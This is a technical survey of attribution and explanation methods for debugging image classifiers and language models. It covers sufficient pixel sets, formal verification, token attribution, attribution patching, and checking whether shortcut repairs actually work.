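This evidence has a gap, because the positions of the remaining pixels can reveal the class. The first network's predicted class determines which pixels remain, and that prediction is usually right. In an extreme case, if the search always left a pixel in the top left corner for cats and in the top right for dogs, a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using predicted classes instead of true labels. This avoids adding information about the true class of misclassified photos, but it doesn't remove the problem.

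Networks trained on a few random pixels from each image still reached about 50 percent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing, so those pixels contain information about the class. Networks trained on full photos scored only 10 percent on random pixels because they couldn't use the information in that form. A failed sufficiency test can therefore mean that the network wasn't used to masked images, not that the pixels lacked evidence.

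Other results fit both readings. One ResNet18 labelled the remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second, with different starting weights, labelled the same remnants with only 25.8 percent accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that the dataset contains many different patterns a network can learn, but the search may also have exploited quirks of the first network. Training with a random 20 percent of pixels missing made the sufficient sets larger and raised accuracy on corrupted photos by 5 to 6 percentage points. The networks may have learned better features or only adapted to missing pixels.

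Misclassified photos had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, which suggests a practical problem. The networks' lower confidence on the misclassified photos can't explain the smaller sets, because lower confidence would normally mean that more pixels were necessary.

The study shows that networks can classify images from pixels that people find meaningless. It is much weaker evidence that they depend on those pixels when given the whole photo. A developer who suspects that a network relies on the border of an image can change only the border, which produces an image much closer to the training data than a nearly empty one.

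### Proofs that cover a range of values

Formal verification considers every value in a range instead of one filling. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define a set *S* as sufficient for an input *x* with predicted class *t* if

argmax_j *f*(*x_S*; *x̃*_rest)_j = *t* for every *x̃* within a distance *ε* of *x*.

The pixels in *S* keep their values. In the experiments on images, every other pixel can take any value within *ε* of its original one, in any combination. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the label never changes.

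The standard way to find a minimal set uses one query per pixel:

1. Fix every pixel at its original value.
2. Ask the verifier whether the label would still be certain if one more pixel could vary, along with any already freed.
3. If so, free that pixel. If not, keep it fixed.
4. Continue until every pixel has had its turn.

A single pass is enough if the verifier answers every query correctly. Freeing more pixels only adds inputs for which the label must hold, so a pixel that must stay fixed at one step can't become unnecessary later. The order in which pixels are tested still affects the size of the final set. On images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues were left with an average of 153 pixels when they tested the least sensitive ones first and 231 when they went through the image in order.

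Each query takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to account for every combination of values. Many verifiers pass ranges through the network and check whether the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network gives wider ranges that contain those of the original, so anything the verifier proves for the smaller network also holds for the original.

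They illustrate this with a simplified network that has three inputs and predicts class 2:

| Fixed inputs | Hidden units | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original three | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| 2 and 3 | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| 3 | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

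In the undecided case, the ranges overlap, possibly only because merging widened them. The method then looks for an input that changes the smaller network's label and tests it on the original network. If the original's label changes too, the pixel must stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged units and repeats the check. It starts with 10 percent of the network's units and adds another 10 percent each time, up to the full network if necessary.

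Given enough time, this finds the same set as the standard procedure. With a time limit, it gets further, as the average sizes show. GTSRB is a collection of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Time limit | Pixels in the image | Pixels left, standard | Pixels left, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 seconds | 784 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 seconds | 1,024 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 seconds | 1,024 | 502 | 231 |

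The guarantee is strong, but it covers only tiny changes to the free pixels. Bassan and colleagues used an *ε* of 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a free pixel can change by at most 1 percent of the range from black to white, and a person would see the same picture. The size of the sufficient set depends on *ε*, much as the result of a masking test depends on what replaces the masked pixels. On MNIST, the set grew from 59 pixels at an *ε* of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012.

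A proof of this kind and a masking test therefore show different things. When Bassan and colleagues checked sets from SIS, only 22 percent met the formal definition on MNIST, 6 percent on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Those sets had kept the label when the other pixels were filled in one way, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to those pixels might still alter it. A set with a proof can also fail when a developer masks everything else. If the lungs in an X-ray form a proven set, slight changes to the hospital's marker can't change the diagnosis, but covering the marker still might.

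### How large a network a proof can handle

Bassan and colleagues used networks with between about 0.4 and 4.2 million weights. The method took an average of two minutes per image on MNIST and almost three hours on GTSRB when it ran to completion.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Two pixels can each be safe to free alone but not together, so the method adds up the worst effect each pixel in a group could have and frees the group only if the total can't change the label. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, it left 322 pixels after 7 seconds, while VeriX+, a leading earlier method, left 338 after 185 seconds. VeriX+ had found a minimal set, but a minimal set isn't always the smallest. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger than VeriX+'s. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations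 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

A different approach describes a whole region of inputs instead of listing pixels. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) derive formulas that guarantee the network's classification of every input that satisfies them. The formulas can also relate features to each other, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Deriving them took about 10 seconds per MNIST image on a network with only 200 hidden units. The formulas had around 200 terms or more, and attempts to simplify most of them ran out of time.

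The largest network that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* had 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 ReLU units, and had been trained to be robust in ways that a verifier can prove. They let pixels vary by 16/255, or about 6 percent of the range. Across three CIFAR-10 images, an average of 733 of the 1,024 pixels stayed in the explanation. For 467 of them, the method found a change that altered the label, and for the other 266, the verifier timed out after 60 seconds per query.

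Each image took 1.8 hours. The older definition, which counts undecided pixels as part of the explanation, took seven hours and found no label-changing inputs, so a developer couldn't have told the important pixels from the undecided ones. The one-pixel-at-a-time procedure would need 50,176 queries for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. If the explanation covered 72 percent of the photo, as these did of their images, it would hardly narrow down where to look for a bug.

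## Attribution in language models

Most language models have billions of parameters, far too many for formal proofs, so developers use gradients and deletion to investigate why a model wrote a wrong answer. The formulas are the same as for images, with tokens in place of pixels, but the output is a series of predictions instead of a single score. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for later steps. A 200-token answer therefore comes from 200 predictions.

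### Choosing a score and counting the passes

A gradient explains one number, so the developer has to choose that number first. For a whole answer, the usual choice is the summed log-probability

*F* = Σ_t log *p*(*y_t* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}),

where *x* is the prompt and *y_t* is token *t* of the answer. Once the answer exists, a single forward pass over the prompt and answer gives every term of this sum, because each position in the text draws only on earlier positions.

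Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences and the answer has 200 tokens. A forward pass over the whole text counts as 1 unit of compute and a backward pass as 2.

| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the summed log-probability | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | one per prompt token |
| Delete one sentence at a time, answer held fixed | 41 forward | 41 | one per sentence and answer token |
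| IG of the summed log-probability, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | 60 | one per prompt token |
| Separate gradient for each answer token | 1 forward, 200 backward | 401 | one per prompt token and answer token |
| Delete one token at a time, answer held fixed | 1,001 forward | 1,001 | one per prompt token and answer token |

Deleting sentences takes about 14 times as much computation as the gradient of the sum, but less than IG and only a tenth as much as separate gradients. Storing intermediate results reduces the computation further, because deleting a sentence doesn't affect the computation for the text before it. Each pass then has to process only about 690 tokens on average, and the total falls to about 24 forward passes. The method requires only the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed text, not gradients.

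Scoring each answer token separately can reveal effects that cancel in a sum. If a retrieved sentence raises the log-probability of one answer token by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, its effect on *F* is zero. The deletion passes show both effects without extra computation. A developer who cares about one wrong word can instead explain that word's log-probability, or its difference from the log-probability of the right word.

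In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient scores for several targets, including one logit, the whole distribution over next tokens, and the model's uncertainty. They tested the scores by removing tokens, using six language models and two datasets. The scores based on the whole distribution or on uncertainty significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Summing the log-probabilities doesn't always save computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same sum but computes scores for each answer position, so the computation it needs grows roughly in line with the length of the answer.

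### When the reasoning gets the credit

Attribution methods that hold the response fixed can miss how the prompt influenced it. For example, the prompt might be "Each box holds 12 pens. Ana has 4 boxes." and the response "12 × 4 = 48. Ana has 48 pens." Deleting "Each box holds 12 pens." hardly changes the probability of the last sentence, because the response still contains "12 × 4 = 48". A gradient from the last sentence also misses the prompt's influence through earlier generated tokens, because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of each token.

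Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, carry the credit back through the intermediate steps:

1. Use any attribution method to score how strongly each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
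3. Multiply the scores along every path from the answer back to the prompt, and add up the paths.

Here are some invented scores for the pens:

| Generated sentence | "Each box holds 12 pens" | "Ana has 4 boxes" | "12 × 4 = 48" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 4 = 48" | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| "Ana has 48 pens" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Direct attribution gives the two prompt sentences 0.05 and 0.15 of the credit for the last sentence. Adding the path through the calculation raises their shares to 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.45 and 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.55.

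Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They masked the prompt sentences from the highest-ranked down and measured the area under the curve of the original output's probability, where a lower area is better. These are the areas for questions that require combining facts from a passage:

| Base method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, with graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, with graph |
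|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 20 steps | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times IG | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Masking one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The graph improved the results in every row, and sentence masking without the graph did better than IG with it. The test somewhat favours sentence masking because both mask sentences in the same way.

A second test used maths problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." It measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. For sentence masking, the graph raised this proportion from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. More than half of the relevant sentences still fell outside that range, even though the padding was easy to tell apart from the problem.

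Scaling the scores to add up to 1 can also mislead. If the model learned a fact in training and doesn't need the prompt to produce it, the graph still shows all the credit divided among the prompt sentences. A developer can check for this by deleting all the retrieved documents at once and seeing whether the answer's probability falls, which takes one extra forward pass.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete steps of the model's own reasoning as well as parts of the prompt. If the 200-token answer has eight sentences, this takes 49 forward passes and measures the effect of every sentence on every later one. They tested four reasoning models on five datasets by removing the highest-ranked steps and measuring how far the log-probability of later steps fell. For a 14-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, the area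 under the curve of this drop was 217, where higher is better. It was 182 for a similar method that compares whole distributions, and 154 at best when a language model ranked the steps. Deleting random pairs of steps as well doubled the number of passes but raised the area only to 219.

These scores apply only to the reasoning as written, so they don't show whether the model would have reached the same answer by other steps. To find that out, a developer has to delete the text and have the model generate a new answer, one token at a time, preferably more than once.

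### Faster tracing through long texts

Deletion becomes slow when the context holds thousands of sentences. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced FlashTrace, which traces importance from the answer back through the reasoning. They report that it is more than 130 times faster than existing methods, and that even one step back through the reasoning makes the scores more faithful.

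*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) scores tokens using two forward passes and one modified backward pass. One forward pass uses the original prompt, and the other replaces the tokens of interest with end-of-text markers while keeping the response fixed. For an operation with input *a* and output *h*, the modified backward pass replaces the usual slope at one point with the slope of the line between the two runs, (*h*₁ − *h*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀). As a result, the token scores add up exactly to the measured change in *F*.

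DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion area of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. On maths problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.380 for masking parts of the text in turn. The test favours DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text markers that DeltaTrace uses.

A separate test measured how often the top-ranked 30 percent of a passage included every fact needed to answer a question. A form of LRP adapted to attention succeeded on 88 percent of 48 questions, DeltaTrace on 85 percent, FlashTrace on 75 percent and masking on 35 percent. So simple masking can beat IG but still do much worse than the newer methods that use a modified backward pass.

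AI agents complicate attribution because they work over many turns and call other software. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each intermediate turn back through its own context. On a benchmark of agent conversations, this raised the share of true source turns found from 18 to 87 percent, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods. But tracing also raised the share from 40 to 77 percent for a scorer that matches texts by meaning and uses no information from inside the model. High recall in this test is good evidence of where the information appeared, but much weaker evidence that the model used it.

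### Dense and sparse scores

One kind of faithfulness test for text keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which avoids a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant words. The flaw is that the test keeps more of the text for a method that gives generally high scores, and the output changes less for that reason alone.

Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives their squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but a test that keeps each word with probability equal to its score keeps an average of 2 words for the first method and 1.26 for the second.

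Xin Huang and Antoni Chan measured this problem in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, first released in January 2026. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, the plain gradient kept 21, IG kept 18, and a method that blanks out one token at a time kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 on the uncorrected sufficiency test, ahead of IG at 0.089 and the gradient at 0.087.

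Their correction raises every score to a power *α*, chosen separately for each map so that the average equals a target *π*. In the example, *α* = 1/2 turns the squared scores back into the original ones, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. These are the averages over five datasets for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, where higher is better in both columns:

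| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| IG | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Blanking one token at a time | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness the gradient is barely better than random and IG is worse. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Its narrow lead on comprehensiveness is doubtful, because they chose how many layers it uses by comparing results on the same measures. With the smaller models, they found that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target exceeded about half of the text. A developer shouldn't put much trust in a small difference between two token maps.

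### Attention as an explanation

An attention weight shows how strongly one part of the model draws on an earlier token. The forward pass already computes these weights, so reading them requires no backward pass. But a weight doesn't show how much the token contributes to the answer. If token A would raise the answer's score by 0.1 at a weight of 1, and token B would raise it by 5, then a head that gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 adds 0.09 from A and 0.5 from B. B contributes more despite its smaller weight.

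Even so, attention had the best sufficiency score in Huang and Chan's table, and it also did well in a comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026). That paper's method, LTP, starts with the vector that the model uses to score the target token and carries it backward through the layers. It gives equal weight to the content that each layer passes on and to the attention and gates that control the flow. Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the resulting vector. LTP takes one forward and one backward pass.

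The score is the correct token's probability when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are missing. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Completing a fact | Question about a passage | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
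| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient performed close to random, although in 2021 it had been the best method for finding planted words in BERT. Average attention nearly matched LTP when the answer was in one short stretch of the passage, but fell far behind on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Rollout, which combines attention across layers, did much worse than average attention. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, also found that rollout highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens in a small sentiment classifier, but judged the methods partly by how sensible their maps looked. Jantsch and colleagues explained only single next tokens, so their results don't show how well LTP would work on a long answer.

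Interventions on attention can be weak too. When Wei and colleagues switched off attention to a step in one layer, instead of deleting the step, the area for the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 217 to 111 at best. Attention weights therefore give a reasonable first guess at which passage an answer came from, but the developer should confirm it by deleting the passage.

### Estimating the effect of internal components

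When the right document is in the prompt, a developer can use activation patching to test directly which part of the network mishandled it. The developer runs the model on the original prompt and on a changed one, copies a component's output from the second run into the first, and measures how much the answer's score changes. Each component needs its own forward pass, so testing every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 passes.

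Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. If *a* is a component's output in the original run and *a′* its output in the changed run, the estimate is

(*a′* − *a*) · ∂*F*/∂*a*.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or about as much computation as four forward passes. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways the estimate can miss an important component.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient estimates of patching. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.999, and patching lowers the token's score before the softmax by 10. The weight falls to about 0.04, but the slope of the softmax at 0.999 is only about 0.001, so the gradient estimate predicts a fall of about 0.01. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the computation after it, avoids this error.

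The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the answer's score by one route and lower it by another, so a small error in either estimate makes the total look like zero. Randomly dropping some routes during the backward pass keeps them from always cancelling. The developer can check for components that the estimate still misses by patching random groups of low-ranked components and seeing whether the output changes.

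*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a procedure that uses extra computation only where it is needed. It estimates the effect of every head, flags the estimates that look unreliable, and corrects those with a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes.

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP, which also scores components from a single backward pass, with exact patching of all 1,024 heads. On a task that requires identifying which of two people received something, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Given the agreement on the top heads, a developer could use LTP scores to choose perhaps 50 heads and then patch those exactly.

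### Questions about prompts and retrieved documents

*TracLLM* lists debugging among the uses for tracing an answer to its context, along with investigating prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The compute requirements below are for the 1,000-token prompt and 200-token answer, assuming the prompt contains ten retrieved documents.

| Question | Method | Cost in forward passes | Main limitation |
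|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer depend on the documents at all? | Delete all of them | 2 | Doesn't show which one mattered |
| Which sentence supported this wrong word? | Delete one sentence at a time | 41 | Misses evidence that appears twice |
| Is one document enough for this answer? | Keep one document at a time | 11 | Misses facts that work only together |
| Which words in a long passage should I check? | DeltaTrace, or LTP for one token | about 3 to 5 | Needs access to the model's internals |
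| Which prompt sentence led to a wrong reasoning step? | Delete prompt and response sentences in turn | 49 | Applies only to the reasoning as written |
| Would the model have answered differently? | Delete the text and generate again | one new answer per trial | Sampling can change the answer too |
| Which attention heads mishandled the evidence? | Attribution patching, then exact patching of 50 heads | about 54 | Can miss saturated or cancelling effects |

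Duplicate evidence is a particular problem with retrieved documents because a search often returns several copies of the same text. If two documents contain the same outdated refund policy, deleting only one may not change the answer, as with the saturated score min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). Running the model with one document at a time would show that each is enough to produce the wrong answer. Shapley values would also credit both documents, but computing them exactly requires testing all 1,024 combinations of ten documents, or about a trillion combinations of 40 sentences. If the developer already suspects the policy text, it is quicker to find and delete every copy, then run the model once more.

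## Deciding how much to spend and confirming a repair

Deleting a suspected passage is a quick way to test a language model because the developer already knows what to delete. Similarly, a developer who can name a shortcut that an image classifier may rely on can add it to some images, remove it from others and rerun the model. This takes one forward pass per edited image and tests reliance more directly than any saliency map. Fast saliency maps are most useful earlier, when the developer has only a vague worry and must turn it into a specific suspicion, which is the hardest part of debugging.

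### A procedure in five steps

1. State the suspected bug as a prediction that an edit could refute, such as "adding the hospital's tag will change other diagnoses to pneumonia". If the suspicion is already this specific, go straight to step 4.
2. Compute a cheap map for every available image, including those that the model classified correctly.
3. Group similar maps and look at a few from each group until one of them suggests a specific suspicion.
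4. Add the suspected feature to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count the labels that change.
5. Search for sufficient sets in the images where the edits gave no clear answer, or where a mistake would do the most harm.

Step 4 needs to test both removing a feature and adding it. Masking the sky in the invented bird photo doesn't change the label, so removal alone would suggest that the sky has no effect on the label. But suppose the wall behind a car is replaced with sky in a photo where both detectors start at 0. The sky detector rises to 0.9 and the "bird" logit to 9, changing the label from "other" to "bird".

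Editing an image may also disturb the network, so it helps to test a control edit of the same size, such as a plain grey patch where the tag would go. If the tag changes 90 labels out of 200 and the grey patch changes 80, the network is probably reacting to pasted patches in general. If the tag changes none of the 200, that is fairly strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on it, because if the true rate of label changes were 1.5 percent or more, there would be no changes in 200 less than 5 percent of the time.

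### Grouping the maps

SpRAy, the clustering procedure that exposed the padding shortcut in aeroplane photos, starts by measuring how similar the maps are to each other. Delzer and Bender describe a common formula, in which two maps *h_i* and *h_j* have the similarity

*s_ij* = exp(−‖*h_i* − *h_j*‖² / 2*σ*²).

This similarity is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and *σ* sets how quickly it falls. The software keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours, then computes the eigenvalues of *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *S* holds the similarities and *D* holds each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps formed three completely separate groups, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the developer looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump to larger ones.

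*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that any attribution method can supply the maps, provided they are put on a common scale. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) downsampled its brain scans and heat maps to 2 mm resolution, clustered them, and averaged the maps in each group so that a person could inspect the group at a glance.

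Comparing maps pixel by pixel works best for a shortcut that stays in one place, such as a tag in a corner. For features that overlap, such as a colour cast and a background texture, Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the scores of a deeper layer, where different channels may separate the two. But they obtained usable groups for only five of their nine datasets. Some of those took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same groups. Finding no suspicious group therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut.

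### A budget for 50,000 images

For networks such as ResNet-50, the times that Khadka and colleagues report are 0.024 for Grad-CAM and 1.544 for DD-CAM. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) supports reading them as seconds, since it lists 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM and 4.036 seconds for Score-CAM, for which Khadka and colleagues have 1.646. For 50,000 photos, this gives:

- Grad-CAM for every photo: 50,000 × 0.024 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.
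- DD-CAM for every photo: 50,000 × 1.544 = 77,200 seconds, or 21.4 hours.
- Grad-CAM for every photo and DD-CAM for 500: 1,200 + 772 = 1,972 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

A developer could spend the 21.4 hours once, but probably not after every retraining. With the mixed plan, the searches take less time than the maps as long as there are fewer than about 780 of them. Adding a suspected tag to all 50,000 photos and rerunning the network should take less than the 20 minutes needed for the Grad-CAM maps, since computing each map already includes a forward pass.

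Grad-CAM fails on vision transformers, so they need another method. Recipro-CAM takes 0.070 seconds per photo and DD-CAM takes 1.93. Mapping every photo with Recipro-CAM and running DD-CAM on 500 of them would take about 75 minutes.

Choosing the photos well matters even more when the search is slow. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Grad-CAM processed 210 photos in about 10 seconds. Extremal perturbations, a method that optimises a mask for each photo, took 4.8 to 6 hours on the same graphics card. At that rate, 500 photos would take 11 to 14 hours, and 50,000 would take at least 47 days.

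A slower method isn't always better. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) chose HiResCAM, a gradient method related to Grad-CAM, to replace occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer on very large microscope images. This cut the time for 87 images from 3.3 days to 2 hours. Every method tested from this family also did better than occlusion on the study's quality measures, although the final choice rested partly on an expert's opinion of the maps.

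### How many maps a person has to look at

Looking at the maps takes far longer than computing them. At ten seconds each, 50,000 maps would take a person 139 hours, so most developers look at a sample. A sample can easily miss a rare shortcut, and Delzer and Bender point out that the maps of images without the shortcut may look valid.

If a share *q* of the images carry the shortcut, the probability that *n* randomly chosen images all lack it is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

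| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance that 200 maps miss it | Chance that 500 maps miss it | Maps needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.007 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 0.37 | 0.08 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 2,995 |

These figures assume the viewer recognises the shortcut whenever it appears. If 1 percent of the images contain it but the viewer notices it only half the time, the row for 0.5 percent applies.

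Sampling within one predicted class can help a lot, because a shortcut is often tied to one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag in about a fifth of the horse photos. If horses make up a twentieth of a collection and no other photos have the tag, 1 percent of all the photos have it. A developer who looks at 20 random horse photos would then have about a 1.2 percent chance of missing the tag. Sampling from the whole collection would take about 440 photos to reach the same chance.

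If a shortcut appears in 1 percent of photos, 500 sufficiency searches on randomly chosen photos would include only about five examples of it. A better sample takes a few photos from every group of maps, including the smallest, and adds the model's most confident mistakes.

### Choosing the test

The best plan depends on how specific the suspicion is, whether the feature is visible and in one place, what type of network is being debugged, and how much harm a wrong verdict would do. The image counts in this table are rough suggestions.

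| Suspicion | Feature | Network | Cost of a wrong verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Visible, in one place | Any image classifier | Low | Edit about 200 images and make control edits |
| Specific | Visible, in one place | Any image classifier | High | Edit every test image, then search those with unclear results |
| Specific | Diffuse, such as blur or a colour cast | Any image classifier | Low or high | Apply the change to whole images and skip the maps |
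| None | Perhaps visible | Convolutional | Low | Map everything with Grad-CAM, group the maps, then edit |
| None | Perhaps visible | Transformer | Low | Do the same with Recipro-CAM, after a masking test on a few images |
| None | Perhaps visible | Either | High | Add about 500 searches, spread over the groups |
| None | Perhaps diffuse | Either | High | Measure accuracy on images from another source |
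| Specific | A passage in the prompt | Language model | Low or high | Delete every copy and generate the answer again |

A wrong verdict can be a false alarm as well as a missed fault. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often mark a tag that the network ignores, so even a low-stakes project should include the edits before anyone starts cleaning the training data. The edits take a few minutes and can prevent days of unnecessary retraining.

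### Training a network to have better maps

Once the edits have confirmed a shortcut, the developer has to remove it. One approach, explanation-guided training, uses masks that people have drawn around the relevant object. It adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + *λ* × guidance loss,

where *λ* sets the strength of the guidance. The guidance loss can penalise maps that mark anything outside the object. It is then tempting to treat the improved maps as proof of the repair.

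Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether the networks' behaviour improves along with their maps. They pasted small pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four kinds of guidance:

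| Guidance | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The object alone on a plain background, with its correct label |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident predictions when the object is covered |
| Invariance | A penalty for gradient scores outside the object |
| Alignment | A penalty for a gradient map that doesn't match the object's mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the masks to create new training images, a form of data augmentation. Invariance and alignment constrain the attributions.

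Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on test images in which the shortcut was random, so it could not help the model. Constraining the attributions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, although it raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 points. Augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from sufficiency, since uncertainty rarely helped.

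Sufficiency worked best against the square and backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because cutting out the object removes both. It helped less against the colour cast, which stays on the object. The transformer relied less on the shortcuts to begin with and showed the same pattern with smaller gains. All these gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose *λ* for each method by its accuracy on the same test images.

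Accuracy on the ordinary test set often fell when accuracy on examples without the shortcut rose. This drop isn't a sign that the repair failed, because the shortcut still predicts the label in the ordinary test set, and a network that stops using it will miss some examples it used to get right.

### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested which evidence the networks used. In the foreground-only test, the network sees the object on a plain background of average colour. In the shortcut-only test, it sees the square, the background or the colour cast without the object, and the shortcut always matches the class. They subtract the second accuracy from the first:

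foreground preference = foreground-only accuracy − shortcut-only accuracy.

Suppose a network is right on 40 percent of the foreground-only images and 90 percent of the shortcut-only images, a preference of −50 points. If a repair changes these accuracies to 60 and 30 percent, the preference rises to +30, and the network is better at recognising the object and relies less on the shortcut. Accuracies of 30 and 20 percent would also raise the preference, to +10, but the network would be worse at recognising the object than before the repair. The uncertainty method sometimes had this effect, so a developer should look at both accuracies as well as the difference.

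Sufficiency gave the most reliable shift towards the object. Some of its improvement on the foreground-only test may come from familiarity, though, because sufficiency trains the network on the same kind of image, an object on a background of average colour. The gain on full images with a random shortcut doesn't have this problem. A developer who repairs a network with masked images should fill the masked areas differently when checking the repair, for example with unrelated backgrounds.

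### Why a better map does not confirm a repair

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A network can reduce the penalty on its maps while still using the shortcut, and two small examples show how.

The invariance penalty uses scores that the software has rescaled to a fixed total. Suppose the gradients inside and outside the object each add up to 2, so half of the attribution is outside. If training triples the gradients inside the object, the share outside falls to 2/8, or a quarter. The map looks much better, but the network is just as sensitive as before to everything outside the object.

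A gradient can also be zero even when a large change to the input would affect the output. Let *s* be the strength of a patch, 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is fully visible, and suppose it adds 3*s*² − 2*s*³ to a logit. The slope is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is zero at both 0 and 1. If every training image has the patch either fully visible or absent, a penalty on the slope is always zero, even though adding the patch raises the logit by 1.

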